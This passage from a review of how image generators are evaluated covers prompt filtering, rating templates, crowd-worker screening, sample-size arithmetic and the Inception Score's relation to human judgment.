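The results for Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 still conflicted. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was significantly better in the word ratings and on the five-point scale, while Imagen was significantly better in the question template and the side-by-side comparison. Both results can't be right if all four templates measure the same thing, and more ratings of the same kind would only confirm the contradiction.

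### Dropping the prompts that are hard to judge

Wiles and colleagues suspected that some prompts caused conflicts because raters could not tell what a correct image would look like. A rater who has never seen a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, can't say whether the picture shows one, and there is no exact test for whether a sculpture is "futuristic". The team therefore kept a prompt only if, for every model and all three templates that score single images, raters disagreed on it less than half as much as on the prompt with the most disagreement. This left 531 of the collected prompts and 725 of the skill prompts.

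The researchers had selected prompts for high agreement, so finding high agreement in the same ratings would prove nothing. They instead checked the side-by-side ratings, which they had not used to select the prompts. In the paper's table, average alpha rose from 0.45 to 0.47 on the collected prompts and from 0.55 to 0.62 on the skill prompts. The first gain is tiny, and alpha fell for one pair of models.

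On the reduced set of skill prompts, all four templates gave the same result for every pair of models. On the collected prompts, two pairs, including Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5, still had significant results in opposite directions, down from three. When the team pooled both reduced sets, the contradictions disappeared and Imagen beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every template. But more than half of the pooled prompts were skill prompts, on which Stable Diffusion 1.5 was clearly the weakest model. The agreement came partly from this different mix of prompts, so it doesn't show which template was right about the collected ones.

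Removing the prompts that raters disagree about also changes what the test covers. Among the collected prompts, those with the highest agreement averaged 54 characters and those with the lowest averaged 173. Raters agreed about "five cats" and "a black fish" but disagreed about long scenes, named places and lettering. People do ask image generators for such things, and the reduced set understates the advantage of a model that handles them better than its rivals. The reduced set is useful for ranking models dependably on simple requests, but a developer who wants to know how a model handles complicated ones would do better to keep the difficult prompts and find raters who know the subject.

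Two templates that rank the models in the same order still often give different results for individual images. On the pooled prompts, the scores from each of the three single-image templates predicted the side-by-side result for a pair of images only about 71% of the time. This matters little for a ranking based on hundreds of prompts, but it matters much more to anyone who uses the ratings to pick the better of two images or to train an automatic judge.

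### When the template changes the ranking of automatic metrics

Researchers often choose an automatic metric by checking how well it matches human ratings, so the template can also affect which metric looks best. Wiles and colleagues tested two broad kinds of metric. Some, including CLIP and PyramidCLIP, return a single number for how well an image matches a text. Others, including TIFA and DSG, use a language model to write questions about the prompt and a second model to answer them from the image. The paper's own metric, also called Gecko, is the second kind. The table shows results on the collected prompts. The middle columns are rank correlations with human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column is the share of side-by-side choices that the metric predicted correctly.

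| Metric | Five-point | Word by word | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 0.14 | 54.4% |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.27 | 0.26 | 64.3% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 0.26 | 41.7% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 0.35 | 49.6% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 0.42 | 73.1% |
| Gecko | 0.58 | 0.43 | 72.2% |

DSG is much better than PyramidCLIP at predicting five-point scores and much worse at predicting side-by-side choices. TIFA falls from fourth place to last.

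A likely reason is that TIFA and DSG score an image by the share of questions answered correctly, so two images of the same prompt often get identical scores. For the prompt about cars, DSG gave all four models' images 0.25. Ties don't identify a winner, so each tied pair probably counts as a miss. PyramidCLIP almost never produces ties, but its scores may be hard to compare across prompts. That would weaken a correlation over many prompts without affecting comparisons between two images of the same prompt.

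A researcher who collected only five-point ratings would therefore choose DSG over PyramidCLIP, even for tasks PyramidCLIP does better, such as picking the best of several images. Wiles and colleagues advise teams with a small budget to test metrics against at least one template that scores single images and one that compares images.

### Naming what to look for, and counting it

Wording had an even larger effect in the diversity experiment by Albuquerque and colleagues. Raters comparing sets of four images matched the intended answer far more often when the template named the attribute to look at. With sets of eight, accuracy was 26.7% when the template named no attribute and only 53.3% when it named one. It rose to 77.9% when the template also asked raters to count the different values of the attribute in each set, such as colours, before choosing.

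Raters could answer that the left set was more diverse, that the right one was, or that they were equal, and they could also say that they were unable to answer. Someone picking at random among the first three would be right a third of the time, so raters without a named attribute did slightly worse than that. One reason may be that some sets varied both things at once, such as eight kinds of flower in eight colours. A rater asked simply about diversity would probably choose such a set over roses in eight colours. If only colour counts, the two are equal, and the answer is marked wrong. (The paper's account of its own answer key contradicts itself on which sets should count as equal, but this is the reading that fits its definition of diversity.)

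The drop from four images to eight is easier to explain by effort. People can take in four pictures at a glance, but with eight they have to look back and forth, and some will settle for a general impression. Counting makes them look at every image, and it wasn't slow. Raters in the main study averaged 32 seconds per comparison with the counting template.

Raters' final choices followed their counts closely, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers take this as a sign that counting kept raters on the task. It also means that counting reduces diversity to the number of distinct values. A set with seven red apples and one green one gets the same count as a set with four of each, though many people would call the second more varied. The counting template is a good choice if the researcher wants to measure the number of values.

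The main study also used counting, and its side-by-side ratings reached alphas above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for Wiles and colleagues' side-by-side ratings of alignment. The two studies measured different qualities with different images, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. Still, the high alphas in the main study show that side-by-side ratings can be reliable.

### Image size and zoom

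Papers also differ in how they display the images. Otani and colleagues found one that showed every image at 256 by 256 pixels and others that used different resolutions for different models. All 20 papers with human raters reported the question and the answer labels, but they often omitted details of the display, and only five reported the instructions.

Either choice can favour a model. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels on each side merges every 16 pixels into one, which can hide a deformed finger or garbled lettering. Mixed resolutions keep such flaws visible, but they also give raters a reason to prefer the larger, sharper picture regardless of what it shows. Otani and colleagues did not measure either effect. The HYPE results are consistent with flaws being easier to see in larger images, since workers made fewer errors with large StyleGAN faces than with small ones. But the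 two tests also used different photographs and separately trained versions of StyleGAN, so they do not isolate the effect of size.

An image's size in pixels doesn't determine its physical size on the screen. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by bringing all participants into a laboratory with a 27-inch screen about 70 centimetres away. Online studies can't do this. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025), an online study of compressed photographs, required a screen of at least 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and its participants commonly had 13-, 22- or 32-inch displays. If a 13-inch and a 32-inch screen both ran at the minimum resolution, the study's 620-pixel-wide images would have been about 9 centimetres wide on the smaller screen and 23 on the larger.

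Most of what is known about zoom in this material comes from compression research, which studies how far a file can be shrunk before people see the damage. The same paper describes a method from the JPEG committee, which sets standards for image files. Viewers see an original photograph with two compressed versions and judge which version is closer to the original. The method enlarges the images, exaggerates the errors and makes the pictures flicker so that faint damage becomes visible. Scores collected this way overstate what people would notice in ordinary viewing, so the method also includes a smaller number of comparisons without these aids, which researchers use to convert the scores back to a normal scale.

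Studies of generated images could borrow this design. Letting raters zoom in probably has a similar effect to giving them more time, because it helps them find small flaws. Fidelity scores would then measure how an image looks under close inspection when raters can zoom, and how it looks to a casual viewer when they can't. A study that leaves zoom to each rater's browser and habits will mix the two kinds of score.

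### Reference images and swapping images in place

In compression studies, raters usually see the original image. In *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026), 610 people made 74,925 comparisons, judging pairs of compressed images against the original photograph without knowing which program had made each one. Raters need the original in such a study because some of the programs use GAN training and can invent convincing detail. Without the original, a viewer might prefer a crisp texture that was never in the photograph.

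A generated image usually has no original, but some studies of text-to-image models show raters the real photograph that belongs to the caption, as Otani and colleagues note. This can help when raters don't know what real images in the collection look like. Salimans and colleagues suspected that their workers were unfamiliar with the blurry real pictures in CIFAR-10. Showing the photograph can also distort the ratings, because raters may judge how closely the image resembles it instead of whether the image looks real or matches the text. If the photograph shows a man on a red bicycle in a park, an image of him on a blue one in a street may lose points, although it fits the caption just as well. Otani and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect. It is safer to show raters what real images look like with photographs of other subjects, as Denton and colleagues did in effect when they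 let volunteers look at examples before the test.

An interface can also alternate two images in the same place on the screen. In the online compression study, people held down a button to switch between the original and the compressed version, at most twice a second so that the images did not flicker. They then rated the damage from 0 to 100 on a scale without marked levels. Alternating the images makes any difference show up as a change at one spot, so viewers don't have to look back and forth and remember details, as they do when the images are side by side.

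The ratings correlated at 0.89 with scores for the same images from the JPEG committee's more sensitive method. But they were inconsistent at medium levels of damage, and raters gave some compressed images better scores than the originals. The researchers discarded 116 of the 179 completed batches, mostly because raters had answered check questions wrongly. They did not test a side-by-side version, so the study does not show how much swapping the images in place improved the ratings, even for compressed photographs.

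The method is also hard to apply to most generated images because it needs two pictures that line up point by point. Two models asked for a picture of a dog will put the dog in different places and in different light, so switching between their pictures changes everything at once and no particular difference stands out. The method is better suited to tasks that start from an existing image, such as colouring an old photograph, filling in a missing part or editing one object. A rater who switches between the original and the result would see at once if the program had also altered a face it was supposed to leave alone.

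## Who rates, how many ratings are needed and what they cost

Papers on image generation often leave out details readers need to judge their human ratings. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers from 2017 to 2022 and counted which details appeared in the 20 that used human raters. The other 17 used only automatic scores.

| Detail | Papers reporting it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of images or prompts | 18 |
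| Number of raters | 11 |
| Ratings per image | 4 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Qualifications required of raters | 2 |
| Agreement among raters | 0 |

In 16 of the 20 papers, readers can't tell whether an image's score comes from one person or from ten.

The best recent count of what papers report about their human ratings comes from research on text. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long computer-generated texts. Of these, 77% gave the number of raters, 46% reported agreement between raters and 29% mentioned pay. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details on the study's checklist, even though any mention counted, however brief. These papers did better than the image papers up to 2022, but reporting customs differ between fields. For example, *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*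 (2024) found that only 6 of 94 captioning papers with human raters reported agreement.

The evidence for image generation is more scattered. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Image generation evaluation*, found studies with 3 to 1,000 raters. An appendix to *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) reviews some well-known papers on diffusion models and finds that several don't state how many people took part. The GLIDE paper, for instance, reports 2,500 comparisons but not how many people made them.

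Some recent papers report much more. In *TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students rated 900 images of posters, slides and other text-heavy designs, with three ratings per image. The paper gives separate alphas for four qualities in two languages (0.62 to 0.78). *KnowVis* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.72, calculated before anyone reviewed the ratings that differed by more than one point. Reviewing disagreements brings the scores closer together, so an alpha calculated afterwards would partly measure the effect of the review.

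Published rankings can be correct despite poor reporting. *ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) had people rate about 30 image generators and editors under one set of rules, and 83% of the rankings it checked from earlier papers held up. But a reader of any one paper can't tell whether its ranking is among the 83%.

Otani and colleagues offer a reporting template, with a table and a paragraph to fill in. It covers the numbers of captions, raters and ratings per image; the models and criteria; the platform, qualifications and pay; the interface and instructions; and alpha. The 20-item checklist by Mei and colleagues adds items such as which answers the researchers discarded, how they resolved disagreements and how uncertain the results are. Mei and colleagues expect most studies to be able to report 15 or 16 of the 20 items.

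### Screening crowd workers

The rules for admitting workers can change a score more than many improvements to a generator would. Otani and colleagues gave four groups of Mechanical Turk workers the same task on the same day, using the set-up from their test of question wording, with three ratings per image.

All workers had to be over 18 and willing to see potentially offensive content. The first three groups also needed at least 5,000 completed tasks, with 99% approved. The second and third groups had to be in an English-speaking country, and the third also had to pass a short test. Workers in the fourth group had Masters status, which Amazon grants for good performance using unclear criteria.

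| Workers admitted | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Seconds per task | Fidelity, Stable Diffusion | Fidelity, photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
| Experienced, English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 |
| The same, with a skill test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 1.61 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

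Among experienced workers with no other filter, Stable Diffusion came within one point of real photographs. Among Masters, the gap was twice as large.

Otani and colleagues suspect that the first group was inattentive, since these workers were the fastest and agreed least. The averages fit a simple version of this explanation. If half of the first group's ratings came from people who gave everything a 5, and the other half matched the Masters' ratings, Stable Diffusion would average (2.65 + 5) ÷ 2, or 3.83, and the photographs 4.79. The actual averages were 3.81 and 4.78. Under the same assumption, the alignment scores would be 4.59 and 4.91, and the actual scores were 4.63 and 4.94.

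This shows how inattention can make a generator look better. Someone who gives every image a 5 adds nothing to the difference between generated images and photographs, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of such ratings. The result doesn't prove that half of the ratings were careless, because attentive but lenient workers could produce similar averages. The assumption also implies an alpha for fidelity of about 0.2, so the real ratings were less orderly than it predicts.

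The location requirement improved agreement on fidelity the most, even though workers can get around it with software that disguises their location. The skill test raised agreement on alignment but not on fidelity. It also shrank the pool of workers so much that collecting the ratings took far longer. The team chose Masters for its main study because their agreement was relatively high and using them did not lengthen the total collection time.

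*SCOOTER* (2025) criticises the protocol for publishing its eligibility rules, since people who know the rules can misrepresent themselves to get in. This objection applies mainly to what workers report about themselves, such as their first language, which the skill test asked about and anyone could claim was English. Publishing the requirement of 5,000 approved tasks does less harm, because that record comes from the platform.

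### Attention checks, scripts and AI answers

Besides filtering workers before a task, researchers can test them during it with attention checks, which are questions that anyone paying attention would get right. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study in which people answered questions about pictures, recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. It included one check with every 30 questions, eight in total, and accepted people who failed at most two. Of the 100 people in the final analysis, 84 failed none, 11 failed one and 5 failed two.

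Checks of this kind catch people who ignore the task altogether, but often miss those whose attention wanders. Someone who stops paying attention a fifth of the time, and fails every check that comes up during those lapses, still has about an 80% chance of failing no more than two checks out of eight.

Workers also use software to get through tasks faster. Otani and colleagues found many submissions that seemed to come from automation tools, which leave unnatural patterns in the record. Because the team estimated the time per task from the interval between submissions, these tools can make a careful worker look hasty, or the reverse. But many crowd workers rely on the tools and will avoid tasks that block them.

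A worker can also give the picture and question to an AI model, which is harder to detect. The 2026 portrait study described earlier found that some models already recognise generated portraits better than young adults do. A worker who copied such a model's answers could pass any check with a known answer. If several workers used the same model, their answers would also agree, and alpha would rise. The researchers would then have very consistent ratings from the model instead of the human opinions they had paid for.

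Ratings are much harder to collect in supervised sessions. For *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), 15 people with professional experience in photography or image evaluation worked in a laboratory with a 4K screen and handled no more than 30 images a day. They labelled images and wrote questions about them, and at least three other experts reviewed every annotation. The work cost about $15,000 at roughly $10 an hour, which comes to about 1,500 hours, or 100 per expert.

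### Students, experts and small panels

Many researchers avoid the problems of crowd work by recruiting raters they know. Twelve unpaid student volunteers from the researchers' own group each rated the same 100 cases for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images. Such raters have little reason to cheat, but they may share the researchers' views about what counts as a stereotype, and high agreement among them would not show whether they do.

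A rater's background may also affect which method looks best. In *StyleGallery* (2026), 50 people scored style-transfer results from the paper's own method and two competitors. Participants without a computer science background scored one competitor higher and the other lower than the rest did. The paper suggests that they relied more on first impressions. But there were only about 12 of them, judging ten sets of results, so the difference could be due to chance.

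Careful selection can't make raters agree if they understand the question differently. *Editor's Choice* (2026), a study of image editing, narrowed its Mechanical Turk workers to eight highly qualified people. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.61 on whether the edit had left the rest of the picture intact, but only 0.28 on image quality. A small panel also gives each person's taste more weight. If eight workers share the ratings equally, one with unusual taste supplies an eighth of the data.

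### What 15,000 ratings cost

Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 for each of the 15,000 ratings in their main study, or $750 before the platform's fees.

The 148 workers finished in 30 hours. The median task took 18 seconds, so the job took about 75 hours of work in total, and a typical worker earned $10 an hour. Adding another model would take 3,000 more ratings and cost $150. The 2,400 ratings on DrawBench cost $120 and arrived in 1.7 hours.

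Recent pay rates are similar. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) paid its raters about $10 an hour to compare pairs of images, and *HumanVQA* paid $14. At $14 an hour, the same 75 hours would cost $1,050.

Costs rise quickly when researchers want ratings for training an automatic judge. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a collection of about 100,000 generated images and videos with human scores, cost about $150,000, or $1.50 per item. An international guideline recommends 15 raters per item, but the team considered this impractical at such a scale and collected an average of at least 3 ratings per item for the training set and at least 12 for the test set. This division is sensible because a model trained on many items can average out some of the noise in individual scores, while noise in the test set makes it harder to tell whether the model is right.

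*RAISE* (2025) collected almost as many ratings as the study by Otani and colleagues, but more per image. Its 47 participants gave 14,100 ratings of how real an image looked, and every image received at least 23.

### More prompts or more raters per image

To measure how much the choice of prompts affects the scores, Otani and colleagues drew 500 random samples at each of several sizes from their 1,000 captions and recalculated every model's score for each sample. With small samples, the models' ranges of scores overlapped widely, so a different choice of prompts could have changed the ranking.

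Otani and colleagues give two different figures for how many prompts are enough. In the survey section, they write that their experiment shows a need for "more than 500" samples. In the section on the experiment, they write that "more than 100" prompts are needed for their four models.

Both figures can be right, because the number depends on how close the models are. A common standard is that a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) while using a 5% threshold for significance. For a difference of g standard deviations between two models, the required number of prompts is approximately

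n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ g²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The closest models in fidelity were GLIDE and CogView2, 0.39 standard deviations apart, which gives n = 103. The closest in alignment were LAFITE and CogView2, 0.18 apart, which gives n = 484. The paper doesn't explain its two figures this way, but they are close to these values.

Many of the surveyed papers rated fewer than 100 images per model. With 100 prompts, a study would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference in alignment between LAFITE and CogView2.

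Otani and colleagues also varied the number of raters. They collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and 13 generated images, then drew smaller samples. With few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the photographs on alignment with the captions. The experiment used captions on which earlier raters had disagreed, so it exaggerates how unstable ordinary ratings are. As a cautious rule of thumb, the researchers suggest looking for a difference of more than 0.5 points when there are few ratings per image.

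For comparing models, a fixed budget usually goes further on new prompts than on extra ratings of the same images. Suppose half of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between images and half from disagreement among raters. The variance of a model's average score is then

½ ÷ (number of images) + ½ ÷ (number of ratings)

in units of the variance of a single rating. With 3,000 ratings, using 1,000 images with three ratings each gives 0.00067, while 3,000 images with one rating each gives 0.00033. The second design reduces the standard error by 29% for the same money. Its drawback is that nobody can calculate alpha from one rating per image. A reasonable compromise is to collect several ratings for a few hundred images and one for the rest.

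Studies also usually rate only one image per prompt from each model, although the same model produces a different picture each time. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues ran the same 200 prompts through nine generators three times and used an automatic tool to score how well-formed the lettering was. One generator's average varied by 4.4 points out of 100 between runs, and two pairs of generators swapped places in the ranking.

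### How many votes separate two models

In a paired comparison, the required number of votes depends on p, the share of comparisons that the better model would win in the long run:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ¼ ÷ (p − ½)²

Detecting a win rate of 55% requires about 785 votes, and detecting 52% requires about 4,900. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference from an even split, so halving the difference quadruples the number of votes.

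The formula assumes independent votes, but one person usually casts many, and personal taste links them. Someone who likes saturated colours will keep voting for the model that produces them. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

design effect = 1 + (votes per rater − 1) × correlation

where the correlation is between two votes by the same rater. If 30 raters cast 100 votes each and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Their 3,000 votes are therefore worth only 3,000 ÷ 5.95, or about 500 independent ones.

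Even a correlation of 0.05 represents noticeable differences in taste. If two models are equally popular overall, individual raters' win rates for the first model have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. About two thirds of raters would choose that model between 39% and 61% of the time, and the rest would have stronger preferences.

More votes from the same people soon add little. If each of the 30 raters cast 1,000 votes, the total would be equivalent to 589 independent votes, and it could never exceed 600 (30 ÷ 0.05) however many votes they cast. Reaching the 785 needed for a 55% win rate would therefore take at least 40 raters. The template by Otani and colleagues is useful here because it includes both the number of raters and the average number of tasks each completed.

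Their own study limited each worker to 250 tasks, and the average was 101. Some workers still gave consistently high or low scores, and a few did so even after the team corrected for which images they had seen. When each worker rates every model equally often, a strict worker lowers all the models' scores together without changing the ranking, but a worker's preference for one model's style can still change it.

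### Many votes on the same few images

Votes on the same pair of images are also correlated, because everyone sees the same strengths and flaws. In *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026), 26 participants judged the same 30 cases, giving 780 evaluations. They chose among eight methods, but the arithmetic is simpler with two. If 26 people vote on each of 30 pairs, and two votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.4, or 11. The 780 votes would then give about as much information as 70 independent votes.

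High agreement therefore makes the verdict on each pair more dependable, but it also means that an extra vote on that pair adds little to what is known about the models in general.

In *FVH-Bench* (2026), five raters judged how harmful 100 generated images were compared with plain-text versions of the same content, which produced 1,000 scores. The paper is unusually clear that its sample is 100 pairs and five raters, not 1,000 independent units.

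One remedy is to count each pair of images once. *Alchemist* (2025) had three professional assessors judge each pair and ran its significance test on the majority verdicts. This accounts for linked votes within a pair, but not for links between votes by the same assessor on different pairs. It also requires more votes than necessary if the votes are independent. A model that wins 55% of single votes wins 57.5% of majority verdicts, so a study needs about 350 pairs, or 1,050 votes, instead of 785 votes.

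Another remedy is to resample whole prompts, as Zhaoqianqian and colleagues did. They drew 50 prompts at random from the 50 in each language, allowing repeats, kept all the ratings for each one, and recalculated the ranking, repeating the process 20,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the ranking depends on the prompts, but not how much it depends on the six students, who each gave an average of 450 ratings. Estimating the students' effect would require resampling them too, and six people are too few for a good estimate.

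Spreading each person's votes over many models reduces the damage. In the first stage of their style-transfer study, Deng and colleagues collected 17,568 votes from 122 people, or 144 each. The 12 methods formed 66 pairs, so each person compared any two methods only about twice, and one person's taste had little effect on the result for any pair. But each pair received only 266 votes on average, which is enough on its own to detect a win rate of 60% but not 55%.

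### Why close models are expensive to compare

The table shows how the cost grows as two models become more alike, assuming $0.05 per vote. The last two columns apply the correction for raters who cast 100 votes each, with a correlation of 0.05.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Independent votes | Cost | Votes at 100 per rater | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 196 | $10 | 1,170 | $58 |
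| 55% | 35 | 785 | $39 | 4,670 | $234 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | $245 | 29,200 | $1,460 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | $980 | 117,000 | $5,840 |

The last row would take almost 1,200 raters. By this calculation, many published studies can detect only large differences. In the human evaluation in *It Takes Two to Tango*, for example, 33 people judged 25 pairs for each of three diffusion models. That makes 825 votes per model, which would be just enough to detect a 55% win rate if all the votes were independent.

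Careless raters raise the cost further. If half of all votes are random, a true win rate of 55% appears as 52.5%, and a study needs about 3,140 independent votes instead of 785. Researchers could pay careful raters three times as much per vote and still spend less. In the experiment by Otani and colleagues, the Masters took about twice as long per task as the least selected group, but their ratings showed twice the gap between Stable Diffusion and the photographs.

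*Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) points out that the cost of comparing every pair of models grows with the square of the number of models. At $234 a pair, comparing five models (10 pairs) would cost about $2,300, and comparing 20 models (190 pairs) would cost about $44,000. A Bradley–Terry model can reduce the cost by using indirect comparisons, but nearly equal models remain hard to separate. Confirming the 6-point Elo lead at the top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for example, would take more than 26,000 independent votes in direct comparisons.

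## The Inception Score and how it was checked against people

A developer comparing dozens of versions of a generator can't collect thousands of paid ratings for each one. Raters' judgments also depend on how the task is set up and on feedback. Salimans and colleagues therefore proposed the Inception Score, which replaces the raters with an image classifier called Inception. This neural network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as goldfish, minivan and espresso.

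### From class predictions to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. The classifier receives a generated image x and returns a probability for every class y. These probabilities, written p(y|x), add up to 1.
2. Averaging the probabilities over all the images gives p(y), the share of each class in the whole set.
3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each image's probabilities are from that average. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart.
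4. The score is the exponential of the mean divergence.

KL for one image = sum over all classes of p(y|x) × ln[p(y|x) ÷ p(y)]

Inception Score = exp(mean KL over all images)

The exponential doesn't affect the order of the models. Salimans and colleagues added it to make the values easier to compare.

Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and four images. If the classifier gives two images a 0.9 probability of being a cat and the other two a 0.9 probability of being a dog, p(y) is 0.5 for each class. Each image has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.368, so the score is exp(0.368) ≈ 1.44. The table compares this set with three others.

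| Predictions for four images (cat/dog) | p(y) | Mean divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 twice, 0.1/0.9 twice | 0.5/0.5 | 0.368 | 1.44 |
| 0.9/0.1 four times | 0.9/0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5/0.5 four times | 0.5/0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/0 twice, 0/1 twice | 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 2 |

The second set gets the minimum because it contains only cats, and the third because the classifier can't identify any of the images. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Salimans and colleagues worried that a generator whose images resembled none of the classes could get an undeservedly high score, since the classifier would spread its probability evenly over the classes. The third row shows that such a generator would score 1.

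Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, prove that the score with ImageNet's classes always lies between 1 and 1,000. They also rewrite it in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. The exponential of an entropy can be read as an effective number of classes, so the score is a ratio:

Inception Score = effective number of classes in the whole set ÷ typical effective number of classes per image

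In the first row of the table, the set has 2 effective classes and each image has 1.38, which gives 1.44 again. The numerator is largest when the set covers all classes equally, so variety raises the score. The denominator is smallest when the classifier puts all its probability on one class, so recognisable objects also raise the score. Neither number directly measures whether an image looks like a photograph.

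### Why the score needs so many images

Salimans and colleagues recommend scoring about 50,000 images because part of the score measures diversity. A single image always scores 1, since its class probabilities are also the average, and ten images can't score more than 10. With 1,000 classes, even a perfectly varied generator needs thousands of images before the average, p(y), is accurate.

Researchers usually divide the 50,000 images into ten batches of 5,000, score each batch and average the results. Barratt and Sharma point out that the batch size affects the score. The real photographs in CIFAR-10 score 9.91 as one batch of 50,000 but 9.81 as twenty batches of 2,500.

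The order of the images can matter far more. Barratt and Sharma report a score of about 64 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 232.2 for the same photographs. The gap most likely arose because Barratt and Sharma's photographs were in class order, so each batch of 5,000 contained only about 100 of the 1,000 classes. Their entropy figures support this explanation, because they imply about 3.9 effective classes per photograph, and a well-mixed set should therefore score up to about 255 (1,000 ÷ 3.9).

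Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the error from using a finite set of images depends on the model. One model can therefore beat another just because its error is smaller, even when both are scored on the same number of images. Chong and Forsyth suggest calculating the score for several set sizes and extrapolating to an infinite set.

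### The original check against raters

Salimans and colleagues write that the score "correlates very well with human judgment". Their only test with outside raters used the CIFAR-10 model described earlier. Workers told its images from real ones with 78.7% accuracy. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of images by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%.

The direction of the change supports the score, since higher-scoring images were harder to recognise as generated. If the filter applied only to generated images and workers judged the photographs as before, their accuracy on generated images fell by twice the overall drop, or 14.6 percentage points. The overall drop of 7.3 points would be statistically significant with about 270 independent votes in each condition. The paper doesn't give the number of votes for this test, although a reviewer had asked for the sample sizes.

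Comparing the top 1% of images with all images can also make a weak relationship look strong. The signal detection model from the real-or-fake tests gives a rough estimate of how weak it might be. Under the same assumptions, and if workers originally made errors equally often on real and generated images, the selected images looked 0.44 standard deviations less artificial than average. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation between an image's score and one worker's impression of it would be 0.44 ÷ 2.67, or about 0.16. The correlation with the average opinion of many workers would be higher, because averaging removes some of the noise.

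The test also ranked single images by Inception Score, although the score is defined for a set of images, and the paper does not explain how. The researchers probably used the divergence between the classifier's prediction for each image and its average prediction over the set. This divergence is high when the classifier is confident about the image and highest when the predicted class is also rare in the set. Such a ranking mostly tests whether recognisable objects look more real, and it can't show whether the score measures diversity as people would.

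To compare whole models, Salimans and colleagues removed their training techniques one at a time and calculated the score for each version. Real photographs scored highest, and models that had partly collapsed, producing too little variety, scored relatively low. The researchers judged by eye that the scores matched the quality of the images. They knew their own models well, and the paper does not mention hiding which version made which image.

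The original evidence therefore makes it plausible that the score can distinguish good from bad versions of similar GANs. But the paper reports a human error rate for only one model on one dataset, CIFAR-10. It reports no correlation coefficient, and calculating one across models would have required ratings of several models.

### Later comparisons with people

In *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019) used five models to generate one image each for 5,000 COCO captions. They asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers to choose the image that best depicted the caption, and collected 10,000 choices in total.

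| Model | Chosen as best | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| OP-GAN | 25.2% | 27.88 |
| DM-GAN | 22.4% | 32.32 |
| Obj-GAN | 21.0% | 24.09 |
| AttnGAN | 16.8% | 23.61 |
| AttnGAN-OP | 14.7% | 24.76 |

Hinz and colleagues conclude that the score does not predict the workers' choices, but the figures are inconclusive. The rank correlation between the two is 0.6, but with only five models, a random order would do at least as well 17.5% of the time. The workers also judged how well each image matched its caption, which the Inception Score does not measure, so a weak correlation would not show that the score fails to measure fidelity.

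*Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024) found a negative correlation between the Inception Score and human ratings. This is an extreme case, because ImageNet's classes are poorly suited to buildings seen from above. Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues also say, in *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019), that the score correlates poorly with human judgment. Barratt and Sharma criticize the score on many points but do not dispute that it tracked human judgment in the setting where Salimans and colleagues introduced it.

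The Inception Score now conflicts with human judgment most clearly on real photographs. In 2016, real photographs had the highest score, which was part of the evidence for the metric. Yang and colleagues recalculated scores for recent ImageNet generators and found that all of them scored higher (256.7 to 318.8) than real photographs (232.2). They also showed 17 people pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same class, and asked which grid had higher fidelity. Real photographs beat every generator in this comparison, including the one that came closest, which had an Inception Score of 310.1.

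A generator can probably score higher than real photographs because photographs are often cluttered. A photograph of a strawberry may also contain a bowl, a spoon and somebody's hand, which lead the classifier to spread its probability over several classes. A generator that puts one large strawberry in the middle of every picture avoids this.

### No comparison with real images

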